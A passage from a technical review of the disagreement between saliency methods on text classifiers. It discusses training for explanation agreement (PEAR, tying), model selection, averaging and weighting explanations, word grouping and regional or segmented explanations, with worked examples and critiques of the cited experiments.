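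Researchers could measure the interactions between pairs of words in ordinary and tied models to test whether entanglement or interactions affect agreement more. If agreement rose even where interactions stayed equally strong, the similarity of the representations would be a more convincing explanation. Testing both models on sentences with negation would show whether the tied one had become too simple.

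### What the new model says about the old one

A tied classifier is a different model from the one it replaces, so its explanations don't apply to the original. The two can have similar F1 scores and still give different answers. For example, two classifiers that each get 83% of sentences right could differ on up to 34% of them.

Even if a tied model made the same predictions as the original classifier, its explanations might not apply to the original. The blogger surajsrinivas points out in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. Tying is therefore useful to someone who can deploy the tied model, but it can't show which of several conflicting explanations of an existing classifier is right.

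### Replications and newer text models

No other group seems to have published a replication of the agreement experiment. Tutek and Šnajder, who devised tying, also co-authored that study. An independent test on a larger encoder or a generative model would be especially useful. In 2024, Kamp and colleagues wrote that the question of why saliency methods disagree on text "remains under-explored".

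*IvRA* (2024), a later study, regularises a language model's attention distribution instead of its hidden representations, to make attention-based explanations faithful, consistent and simulatable. An explanation is simulatable if it helps someone predict the model's output. The study reports better results than existing methods on these criteria, but improving one kind of explanation doesn't necessarily make different saliency methods agree more.

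*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) combines robustness training with explanation-guided training on Transformer classifiers. It scores tokens by scaled attention and compares the top 25% between models that differ only in their random initial parameters. Over six pairs of models, the Jaccard index averaged 0.49, up from 0.36 with baseline training, which means the models shared roughly two thirds of their top tokens instead of half. Because the comparison uses only one saliency method, it doesn't show whether different methods would agree on the same model.

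## Training a model directly for agreement

Conicity and tying change a classifier's hidden representations, and any rise in agreement is a side effect. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead include agreement in the training loss, a method they call PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularizer). They tested it on tabular data with six or seven features, not on text, so the results provide little direct evidence about text classifiers.

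### The loss

For each training example, PEAR computes two explanations of the model's prediction, E₁ and E₂, and measures their Spearman correlation s and Pearson correlation p. Training then minimises

L = (1 − λ) · task loss − λ · [μ · s(E₁, E₂) + (1 − μ) · p(E₁, E₂)]

The task loss is the usual cross-entropy. The weights λ and μ both lie between 0 and 1. A higher λ gives agreement more influence relative to correct classification, and a higher μ gives ranks more influence relative to raw scores. Most experiments used μ = 0.75, and the main comparisons used λ = 0.5. With those settings, the task loss has a weight of 0.5, the Spearman correlation 0.375 and the Pearson correlation 0.125.

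The published equation has a plus sign where the formula above has its second minus sign. Minimising that version would push both correlations towards −1. Agreement rose in the experiments, so the plus sign is almost certainly a slip in the paper.

Ranks cause a technical problem. A small change in a score usually leaves its rank unchanged, so the derivative is zero, and when two scores cross, their ranks jump. Backpropagation then has nothing to work with. PEAR therefore uses soft ranks, fractional numbers that change gradually, from a software package called torchsort. A simple formula shows the idea, although torchsort calculates soft ranks differently:

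soft rank of i = 1 + Σ σ((|aⱼ| − |aᵢ|) / t)

The sum runs over all other features j, σ is the logistic function, and t controls the smoothing. With t = 0.05, the scores 0.90, 0.30 and 0.31 get soft ranks of 1.00, 2.55 and 2.45 instead of 1, 3 and 2. Any increase in the second score now improves its rank slightly.

### Why the gradient and Integrated Gradients

Both explanations have to be differentiable, so Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the gradient and Integrated Gradients. They hypothesized that training these two to agree might make the network more linear. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from the baseline, so the easiest way to make the two match may be for the network to have the same gradient along the whole path.

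This reasoning holds only if Integrated Gradients omits its last step, which multiplies the average gradient by the difference between each input and its baseline. With that step, the two methods rank the words in opposite orders even in the earlier linear model of "good" and "funny". Schwarzschild and colleagues probably omitted the multiplication. When they added random columns to their data, Integrated Gradients ranked those columns highly about as rarely as the gradient did, while gradient times input ranked them highly much more often.

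### Agreement and accuracy on tables

The models were small networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. On California Housing, a dataset with seven features, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96% on test data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not in the loss, rose from little better than chance (56%, or a Kendall's tau of 0.12) to fairly good (79%, or a tau of 0.58).

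Some of the increase might come from longer training, since the networks with λ = 0.5 trained for 50 epochs and the ordinary ones for 30. Training an ordinary network for 50 epochs would have shown how much.

The table gives test accuracy in percent with μ = 0.75.

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
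| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a loss of accuracy acceptable if the network still beats a linear model, which is easier to explain. Every network in the table meets this standard. But on California Housing, the drop of 1.7 points at λ = 0.5 is about half the network's advantage over the linear model. With the Pearson correlation alone (μ = 0) and the same λ, accuracy was 80.3%, below the linear model. The best μ varied between datasets and agreement measures, so anyone using PEAR has to tune two extra settings.

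### Random features and linearity

Agreement could also rise because the explanations have become uninformative. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often a method ranked at least one of them in its top five. On Electricity, this happened in 11.8% of LIME's explanations for ordinary networks and 9.1% for networks trained with PEAR. Random rankings would include at least one random feature in the top five over 98% of the time.

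Across three datasets and six methods, the figure fell in 12 of the 18 comparisons, rose in five and stayed the same in one. All five increases were on California Housing, the dataset with the large gains in agreement, and the biggest was for SHAP, from 8.7% to 20.4%. Schwarzschild and colleagues are right that there is no systematic increase, but the LIME result on Electricity alone gives too favourable an impression.

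The test shows whether the methods distinguish useless features from useful ones. All of them could pass it and still rank the useful features wrongly. A network may also overfit and use a random feature, so a high score for that feature would be faithful. A lower percentage might therefore mean that the network overfits less, not that its explanations are more accurate. Deleting the top-ranked features, or planting a feature known to decide the class, would have tested faithfulness more directly.

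Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether PEAR makes networks more linear. They took planes through three data points, fitted a linear regression to the network's raw score on each plane and recorded the mean absolute error. On Electricity, the error fell as λ increased. Stronger weight decay without PEAR reduced the error by a similar amount but hardly improved agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that linearity alone is not enough to raise agreement.

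The conclusion is probably right, because some pairs of methods disagree even on an exactly linear model, but the weight-decay experiment is weak support for it. Weight decay tends to shrink the raw scores. If every score halves, the absolute error halves too, even though the function is as curved as before relative to its range. Dividing the error by the spread of the scores would show whether weight decay made the networks as linear as PEAR did.

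On text, a more linear classifier would carry the same risk as a tied one, that it can no longer handle negation.

### What text would require

The gradient is already a derivative, so training on it means differentiating twice. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes this as backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, made up of the original forward pass followed by its backward pass. Software only needs the product of the matrix of second derivatives with a vector, so it doesn't have to build the full matrix (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026).

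Integrated Gradients repeats the gradient computation at every point on its path, which slows training. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, measured the training time for a small convolutional network that detects toxic comments. They penalised nonzero Integrated Gradients scores for words such as "gay", so that the classifier would stop treating them as signs of toxicity. Training took one minute without the penalty, six minutes with 10 points on the path and 30 minutes with 50. At the same ratios, fine-tuning a Transformer that normally takes an hour would take six hours with 10 points and 30 hours with 50. These times include a shortcut that Liu and Avci used to speed up training, which was to treat the embeddings on the path as constants.

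*Improving Performance of Deep Learning Models with Axiomatic Attribution Priors and Expected Gradients* (2019) proposes expected gradients, a substitute that needs less computation. It averages over many baselines and can use a few random samples at each training step. But noise in the samples lowers the correlation between two explanations even when the underlying explanations agree, so PEAR might need more samples than other penalties.

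Explaining the hidden representations instead of the embeddings would also save time, because it keeps the second derivatives within the decoder. With a ReLU decoder, however, a penalty on the plain gradient doesn't train the encoder at all, according to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. A penalty on gradient times input does train it.

PEAR would also need one score per token. Liu and Avci sum the Integrated Gradients scores over each token's embedding. Summing the plain gradient this way would make the result depend on an arbitrary coordinate system, and taking the gradient's length instead would lose the sign. Gradient times input avoids both problems, but on BERT it found planted words exactly as often as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, and both usually missed them. Training a model to make those two methods agree might therefore achieve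 very little.

Texts also vary in length, so software usually pads them to a common length. The correlations must leave out the padding. Suppose a text has 20 real tokens and 80 padding tokens, and both methods give the padding a score of zero. Even if the real tokens get independent random scores between 0 and 1, the Pearson correlation over all 100 positions is about 0.71.

The emphasis on ranks would also need to change. The two explanations of the Rashomon sentence have a Spearman correlation of −0.25 and a Pearson correlation of 0.99, so the agreement term at μ = 0.75 is only 0.06, and training with PEAR would mostly adjust the ranking of words that hardly matter. A lower μ, or a measure weighted towards the top ranks, would probably suit text better. If a classifier is trained for agreement with zero vectors as the baseline, its explanations might still disagree when the baseline is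 padding tokens.

### Gains that don't carry over to other methods

No published study appears to have applied PEAR to text, although Schwarzschild and colleagues released their code as a software package, *pear xai* (2023). The closest evidence comes from training classifiers to match people's explanations. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), Ferreira, Titov and Aziz fine-tuned a Transformer on SST-2 with an extra loss that pulled one method's scores towards the words people had marked. They then checked whether other methods' scores had also moved towards those words.

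The table shows how well each method ranked the marked words above the others, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. ALTI and DecompX trace information from the tokens through the layers, and neither was used in training. "Joint" training adds the extra loss to the classification loss, while "constrained" training forces the extra loss to be low.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on SST-2 |
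|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| Joint, on attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 |
| Joint, on gradient times input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 94.1 |
| Constrained, on rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 |
| Constrained, on gradient times input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 91.6 |

Joint training on attention more than doubled attention's score but left most of the others almost unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues infer that the model satisfied the extra loss by changing its top layer, while its lower layers still used the same words as before. The loss was harder to satisfy in this way when it was based on a method that covers the whole network. Joint training on gradient times input barely changed even that method's score, while constrained training changed several methods' scores but lowered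 F1 by about three points. On full film reviews from another dataset, constrained training on gradient times input lowered F1 from 91 to 76 on average, with large differences between runs.

PEAR's two methods both cover the whole network, and its gains extended to LIME on tabular data. But a large Transformer has many more ways to reduce a penalty than a network with three hidden layers. A test on text should therefore measure agreement between methods not used in the loss, and measure faithfulness separately. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives a similar warning about image classifiers.

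### Choosing among equally accurate models

One can also train several models and keep the one with the most suitable explanations, instead of changing the loss. *EXAGREE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searches among models whose loss is at most 5% above that of a reference model. It creates these models by attaching different mask layers to the reference model, and measures a feature's importance by how much the loss rises when the feature's values are replaced at random. A second network learns to predict the importances from the mask. *EXAGREE* then uses differentiable sorting to search for the mask whose importance ranking best matches the one a user requested.

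EXAGREE therefore raises agreement between a model and a user, not between two saliency methods. It also ranks features over a whole dataset instead of for one prediction, and it was tested on six datasets, all tabular. Li and colleagues used the weights of a logistic regression in place of a real user's ranking. They report that Spearman correlation rose by up to 0.43 when the original model was a neural network and by up to 0.51 when it was a logistic regression, but both gains are relative to an average of baselines that includes a random ranking. Compared with the same importance measure on the original neural network, the gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.19.

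Their faithfulness scores measure how closely the selected model's explanation matches the weights of the reference logistic regression, so a high score doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the selected model.

The same idea could improve agreement between saliency methods on text. Researchers could fine-tune a classifier with ten random seeds, discard any clearly less accurate models, and keep the one on which the methods agree best on validation texts. This needs no second derivatives, so the methods could include LIME. How much it would help depends on how far agreement varies between seeds. The best of ten models should lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so if Kendall's tau had a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, selection would add only about 0.03, compared with the 0.18 that tying added on SST with DistilBERT.

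## Choosing, combining and regrouping explanations without retraining

Someone explaining a classifier already in use usually can't replace it with one trained to make saliency methods agree. They can still choose between the conflicting explanations, combine them, or score units larger than a word.

### What people do when explanations conflict

Krishna and colleagues studied this choice in an online study with 25 people, 12 from industry and 13 from universities. The researchers describe the group as another set of data scientists, but 12 of the 25 had already taken part in their interviews about what counts as disagreement. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicts a criminal defendant's risk score from seven features. Participants judged how much the two explanations in each pair agreed, then said which one they would rely on and why.

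In 68% of the responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw some disagreement, they picked neither explanation in 38% of cases. Otherwise, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time.

A third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another 32% were about one explanation matching intuition better, and 23% were about LIME and SHAP being suited to tabular data. Theory, publication date and data type are the same for every prediction, so they can't show which explanation is right for a particular one. Matching intuition makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily correct. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. Anyone who rejected that explanation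 because age and race shouldn't matter might have missed a real problem.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of participants used ad hoc heuristics or didn't know how to resolve disagreements. That percentage covers only the 14 people who had met disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method or one with good documentation, five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure such as fidelity. Only six of the 19 people who answered questions about their work applied explanations to text, so the study is weak evidence about people who use text classifiers.

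### Choosing by test or by question

A better rule is to choose the method that does best on a faithfulness test of the classifier being explained. Following it would have meant using the length of the gradient for the BERT classifier with planted words, and either LIME or Integrated Gradients for the LSTM.

Faithfulness tests also conflict. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, by Laberge and Ahmad (2026), notes inconsistencies between the measures, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines the problem for tabular classification. Anyone using a faithfulness test to choose a saliency method therefore has to decide which test to use first.

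Choosing a method on separate validation texts is also safer than picking the best-scoring explanation for each new text. If six methods were equally faithful and their scores on one text varied at random, the best score would average about 1.3 standard deviations above their common mean. Fixing the method in advance also stops people from picking the explanation they like best.

Another approach is to choose the method whose definition fits the question. The earlier text "superb, wonderful cast", where either adjective alone is enough to add a full point, shows how much the question matters:

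| Question | Suitable method | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| How far would the score fall without this word? | Leave-one-out | (0, 0, 0.1) |
| How much would this word add on its own? | Keep only this word | (1, 1, 0.1) |
| How can the whole score be divided among the words? | Shapley value or Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) |

One participant in the user study said that their choice of method depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline or the model's immediate local behaviour. Choosing this way doesn't make the explanations more alike, but it means nobody has to treat them as competing. Errors are still possible, because a method with a suitable definition can still be badly approximated or depend on a poor baseline.

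### A different number of tokens for each text

Software often highlights the same number of tokens for every text, which can leave out important tokens in one text and include irrelevant ones in another. In 2023, Kamp and colleagues proposed setting k separately for each explanation with the peak rule described earlier, so that k is the number of tokens that score above the text's mean and above both their neighbours. For example, suppose a method gives these scores:

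| The | plot | is | clever | and | the | acting | is | truly | superb | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The mean score is 0.23. "Plot", "clever", "acting" and "superb" score higher than their neighbours, but only "clever" and "superb" are above the mean, so k is 2. A fixed k of 2 would highlight "truly" and "superb" and miss the praise for the plot.

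Kamp and colleagues tested the rule on sentence pairs from e-SNLI, using the same task and six saliency methods as their later work on phrases. The texts average 21 tokens, of which annotators marked about four as important. Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT with ten random seeds and kept the model whose explanations differed least from those of the other nine. This model had an F1 of 0.89.

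With a fixed k, LIME and SHAP agreed most, while every pair that included gradient times input or Integrated Gradients was among those that agreed least. The new rule increased those two methods' agreement with other methods the most. The table shows the change compared with each fixed k.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
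| Integrated Gradients | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

There was no improvement over a fixed k above 5. The gains over k = 4, the number closest to the annotators' average, were very small. Kamp and colleagues also say the agreement scores are summed, so the gain for a single pair may be even smaller.

Chance could account for gains of this size. The rule selected an average of 7.3 tokens for Integrated Gradients and 4.5 for SHAP. The agreement score gives half a point to a token that only one of two methods selects, so two random selections of four tokens out of 21 would score about 0.55, and random selections of 7.3 and 4.5 tokens would score about 0.58. The gain of 0.10 for gradient times input over k = 1 is larger than chance would produce, but few people would highlight only one token in a text of this length.

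A random sequence of 21 scores would have about six peaks above the mean, so the 7.3 peaks of Integrated Gradients aren't evidence that the rule has found distinct signals. The rule also never selects two neighbouring tokens. It would highlight at most one word of "not bad", and a reader who sees only "bad" highlighted in a positive review will be misled. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated tokens may not match how people group words into phrases.

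The rule changes only which tokens the user sees. The scores stay the same, and so does any rank correlation between them.

### Averaging explanations

Some participants in the user study said they would combine the two explanations. Rieger and Hansen proposed a version of this in 2019, normalising several explanations of an image classifier and taking their average. The case for averaging rests on a simple identity. Let e₁ to e_m be the scores that m methods give to one token, ē their mean and t the true score. Then

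(ē − t)² = (1/m) · Σ (eⱼ − t)² − (1/m) · Σ (eⱼ − ē)²

When several methods' scores are averaged, the squared error of the result equals the mean of the methods' squared errors minus the variance of their scores. The error is therefore never larger than the methods' mean error, but it can be much larger than the best method's. If the true score is 1 and three methods give 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.33. Its squared error is 0.44, compared with a mean of 0.67 for the three methods and 0 for the first. Averaging would carry this risk on the BERT classifier with planted words, where the length of the gradient nearly always found the word and several other methods usually missed it.

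The identity assumes that every method estimates the same true score on the same scale. This holds when we average repeated runs of one sampling method. If ten runs of LIME use separate random samples, averaging them divides the standard deviation of the sampling error by √10, or about 3.2, much as a single run with ten times as many samples would. If the errors of different runs or methods have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

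σ² · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

With ρ = 0.5, the variance of the average stays above half that of a single explanation, however many we average. Adding a near-duplicate provides almost no new information. On the BiLSTM that Jukić and colleagues used, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of 1.00, so including both would have counted the same explanation twice.

Methods with different definitions have no common true score, and the result then depends on how we normalise them. For "superb, wonderful cast", leave-one-out gives (0, 0, 0.1) and Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.1). Four reasonable ways of averaging them produce three different orders:

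| Treatment before averaging | superb | wonderful | cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Divide by the sum of the absolute scores | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Divide by the largest absolute score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Rescale to run from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out assigns only 0.1 points in total, while Integrated Gradients assigns 1.1, so Integrated Gradients dominates the average unless the scores are normalised. Normalisation makes the 0.1 that leave-one-out gives to "cast" count as much as the largest Integrated Gradients score or all of them combined, depending on the type of normalisation. Both methods' scores here are in points of the class score, so averaging them unchanged at least keeps a meaningful unit. Averaging unchanged scores in different units, such as gradient lengths and Shapley values, does not.

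Even the unnormalised average is hard to interpret. Deleting "superb" does not change the score (a fall of 0) and the word's share of the total is 0.5, but the average of 0.25 measures neither of these. Showing the range from 0 to 0.5 would be more informative, because a single average hides the disagreement between the methods.

### Unequal weights

Pirie and others (2023) developed AGREE, a framework for combining explanations with unequal weights. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of explanations for text summarisation, describes it as aggregating scores with alignment metrics. These metrics use an explanation's neighbourhood, meaning the other cases with similar explanations. The approach favours methods that behave consistently across similar cases, which doesn't guarantee that their explanations are faithful to the model.

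Decker and others (2024) instead optimise the weights to make the combined explanation as robust, or as faithful, as possible by a stated measure. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

For the earlier formula f = 2a + 3bc, which represents "enjoyable, not bad", leave-one-out gives scores of (2, 3, 3) and Integrated Gradients gives (2, 1.5, 1.5). If we combine them with weights w and 1 − w, "enjoyable" always gets 2, while "not" and "bad" each get s = 1.5 + 1.5w.

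Suppose the measure compares the fall in score that the explanation predicts with the actual fall, for all seven ways of deleting at least one word. Deleting "not" or "bad" alone lowers the score by 3, and the explanation predicts s. Deleting both also lowers it by 3, but the explanation predicts 2s. Each of these cases occurs twice, with and without "enjoyable", so the total squared error is

4(s − 3)² + 2(2s − 3)²

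The minimum is at s = 2, which means w = 1/3. The combined explanation is (2, 2, 2), with an error of 6, compared with 18 for leave-one-out and 9 for Integrated Gradients.

The combination is better than either method by this measure, but a different measure would give different weights. Leave-one-out alone would be best if we tested only single-word deletions, and Integrated Gradients alone would be best if we tested only deletions that remove "not" and "bad" together. Optimising the weights therefore replaces the disagreement between methods with a disagreement about which measure to use. Although (2, 2, 2) predicts the effects of deletions better, it also suggests that the three words play equal roles, when "enjoyable" has its effect alone and the effect of "not" and "bad" depends on both being present.

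### Scoring words as a group

*Let's Agree to Disagree* notes that rank averaging and top-k selection usually fail to identify the cause of a disagreement. Grouping words directly addresses one cause, the interactions between words. In "enjoyable, not bad", the words "not" and "bad" jointly add 3 points, which the methods divide differently. If we treat "not bad" as one unit, the points don't need to be divided. The table shows the effect of this grouping and two others. For gradient times input, each group's score is the sum of its words' scores.

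| Units | Leave-one-out | Shapley value and Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "enjoyable" / "not" / "bad" | 2, 3, 3 | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 3, 3 |
| "enjoyable" / "not bad" | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 6 |
| "enjoyable" + "not" / "bad" | 5, 3 | 3.5, 1.5 | 5, 3 |
| Whole text | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Three of the four methods agree exactly if the words that interact are in the same group. The methods still conflict when the interaction crosses a boundary between groups. Putting the whole text in one group also makes the same three agree, but the user then learns nothing about individual words.

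Gradient times input gives 6 for "not bad" because it measures a slope. If "not" and "bad" both have the value g, their joint term is 3g², which has a slope of 6 at g = 1, although the term itself is only 3. Adding the leave-one-out scores of the separate words also gives 6. Leave-one-out gives the correct value of 3 only if the software deletes the whole phrase at once.

Laberge and Ahmad prove that, for a family of methods that includes leave-one-out, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, interactions between groups cause the disagreements both between explanation methods and between measures of faithfulness. Without such interactions, a single explanation is optimal by every faithfulness measure they consider. The example fits this result, because scores of 2 for "enjoyable" and 3 for "not bad" correctly predict the effect of deleting any combination of whole units. No set of scores for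 the three separate words could do the same for deletions of individual words.

Laberge and Ahmad call their procedure AGREED (not to be confused with AGREE). It searches for groups that reduce the disagreement, and they demonstrate it on tables and images, not on text. Their presentation also raises the question of how to interpret a group's contribution. "Not bad" is easy to interpret because the phrase has a meaning of its own. But a classifier may also combine words from opposite ends of a review, and a group such as "plot", "although" and "2" would be hard to interpret.

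For text, researchers could look for groups by calculating how each pair of words interacts, as defined earlier, while all the other words are present. A text of 44 tokens has 946 pairs, so this would take 991 runs of the classifier, fewer than LIME's default of 5,000. A review of 200 tokens would need 20,101 runs. Parsing the text into phrases would take much less computation, but a grammatical phrase doesn't necessarily contain the interactions that affect the classifier's output. When Kamp and colleagues compared explanations by phrase instead of by token, random scores would have produced most of the rise in agreement. Any test of grouping needs the same comparison with random scores.

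Grouping also does not remove disagreement caused by different baselines or sampling error. Two methods that use different baselines can still give different scores to "not bad".

An explanation that lists interactions separately would lose less detail. It could give 2 to "enjoyable", 0 to "not" and "bad" individually, and 3 to those two words together. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compares interaction-based explanations with ordinary highlighted tokens on four properties, including faithfulness, agreement with human annotation and simulatability. Earlier studies had evaluated interaction-based explanations on one property at a time. These explanations can be much longer, because a text of 44 tokens could have 946 pair scores as well as its 44 token scores.

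*Sum-of-Parts* converts a differentiable model into one that bases its prediction on learned groups of features, and reports results on both language and vision tasks. It proves that such models can reach zero error in cases where models that score each feature separately can't. But the conversion requires training, so the explanations describe the converted model, not the original.

### Explaining one region at a time

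We can also divide the inputs into regions within which the methods agree, instead of grouping the words of one text. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge et al., 2024) uses a decision tree to find regions where a model is approximately additive. GRANITE, by Herbinger and colleagues, generalises this and several similar procedures, and can reduce disagreement caused by interactions or correlated features.

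The earlier formula f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄ is an example. X₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, so the effect of X₁ on its own averages out to 0 over the whole dataset. With all the other features present, its effect is 3x₁x₂. If we split the data by X₂, both definitions give 3x₁ in one region and −3x₁ in the other. Splitting by X₃ similarly makes the two definitions agree for X₄, because X₄ gives no information about X₃ once X₃ is fixed.

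GRANITE finds such splits automatically. It measures the average difference between two explanations in a region, tries a limited number of ways to cut the region in two along each feature, and keeps the cut that reduces the difference most. It then repeats the process in each part. A penalty on the number of regions removes cuts that reduce the difference too little.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals with ten features describing the time and the weather. One split separated working days, when rentals peak in the rush hours, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. The table shows the percentage of the original disagreement that remained for a neural network on test data. Each level of the tree can double the number of regions, up to eight at depth 3.

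| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure effects on predictions | 26 | 10 | 3 |
| Full and pure importance for accuracy | 36 | 12 | 3 |
| Conditional and marginal effects on predictions | 37 | 15 | 11 |
| Conditional and marginal importance for accuracy | 21 | 9 | 2 |

These large reductions hold on data that GRANITE didn't use to choose the regions. Results were similar for a random forest and a gradient-boosted model. But GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and holidays. If effects change smoothly, it may need so many regions that the explanation becomes hard to read.

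GRANITE can limit the number of regions by splitting the data only to remove interactions among three or more features, leaving interactions between pairs in place. On the bicycle data, this produced one split, by working day, and hour and temperature still had a joint effect within each region.

Herbinger and colleagues applied GRANITE only to tabular data, and it would be hard to use directly on words. The computation needed for the search grows with the square of the number of features, so replacing ten features with a vocabulary of 20,000 words would multiply it by four million. A few broader features, such as whether a review contains a negation, would be more practical.

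Regions also remove some information from the saliency scores. Suppose a region contains only texts with the word "not". Within it, f = 2a + 3bc becomes 2a + 3c, and the methods agree on 2 for "enjoyable" and 3 for "bad". "Not" gets 0 because it appears in every text in the region, including the baseline. Yet deleting it from "enjoyable, not bad" would lower the classifier's output by 3. The user has to read the saliency scores together with the region's definition, or "not" will seem irrelevant.

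### Explaining a long text in segments

*Let's Agree to Disagree* measures how much explanation methods disagree about the output of summarisation models, and explores segmented explanations to reduce the disagreement. Its experiments use text, unlike the tests of AGREED and GRANITE, but they explain summaries rather than class predictions.

One way to use segments is to extend grouping to a larger scale, deleting each segment as a single unit. This removes the conflicts that arise from interactions within a segment, but it doesn't show which sentence or word in the segment mattered.

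Another way is to run the model on each segment separately and explain each result. The methods then have fewer sentences to rank, which raises the agreement expected by chance. If each method picks its top three sentences, two random rankings share on average 8% of their picks in an article of 38 sentences, but 30% in a segment of ten.

Running the model on each segment separately also changes what is being explained, because the model no longer processes the segments together. A review might begin "I expected a masterpiece" and end, three paragraphs later, "This was nothing of the kind". A classifier given only the first segment may label it positive, and every saliency method may agree that "masterpiece" was the reason. Their agreement would do little to explain why the same classifier labeled the whole review negative.
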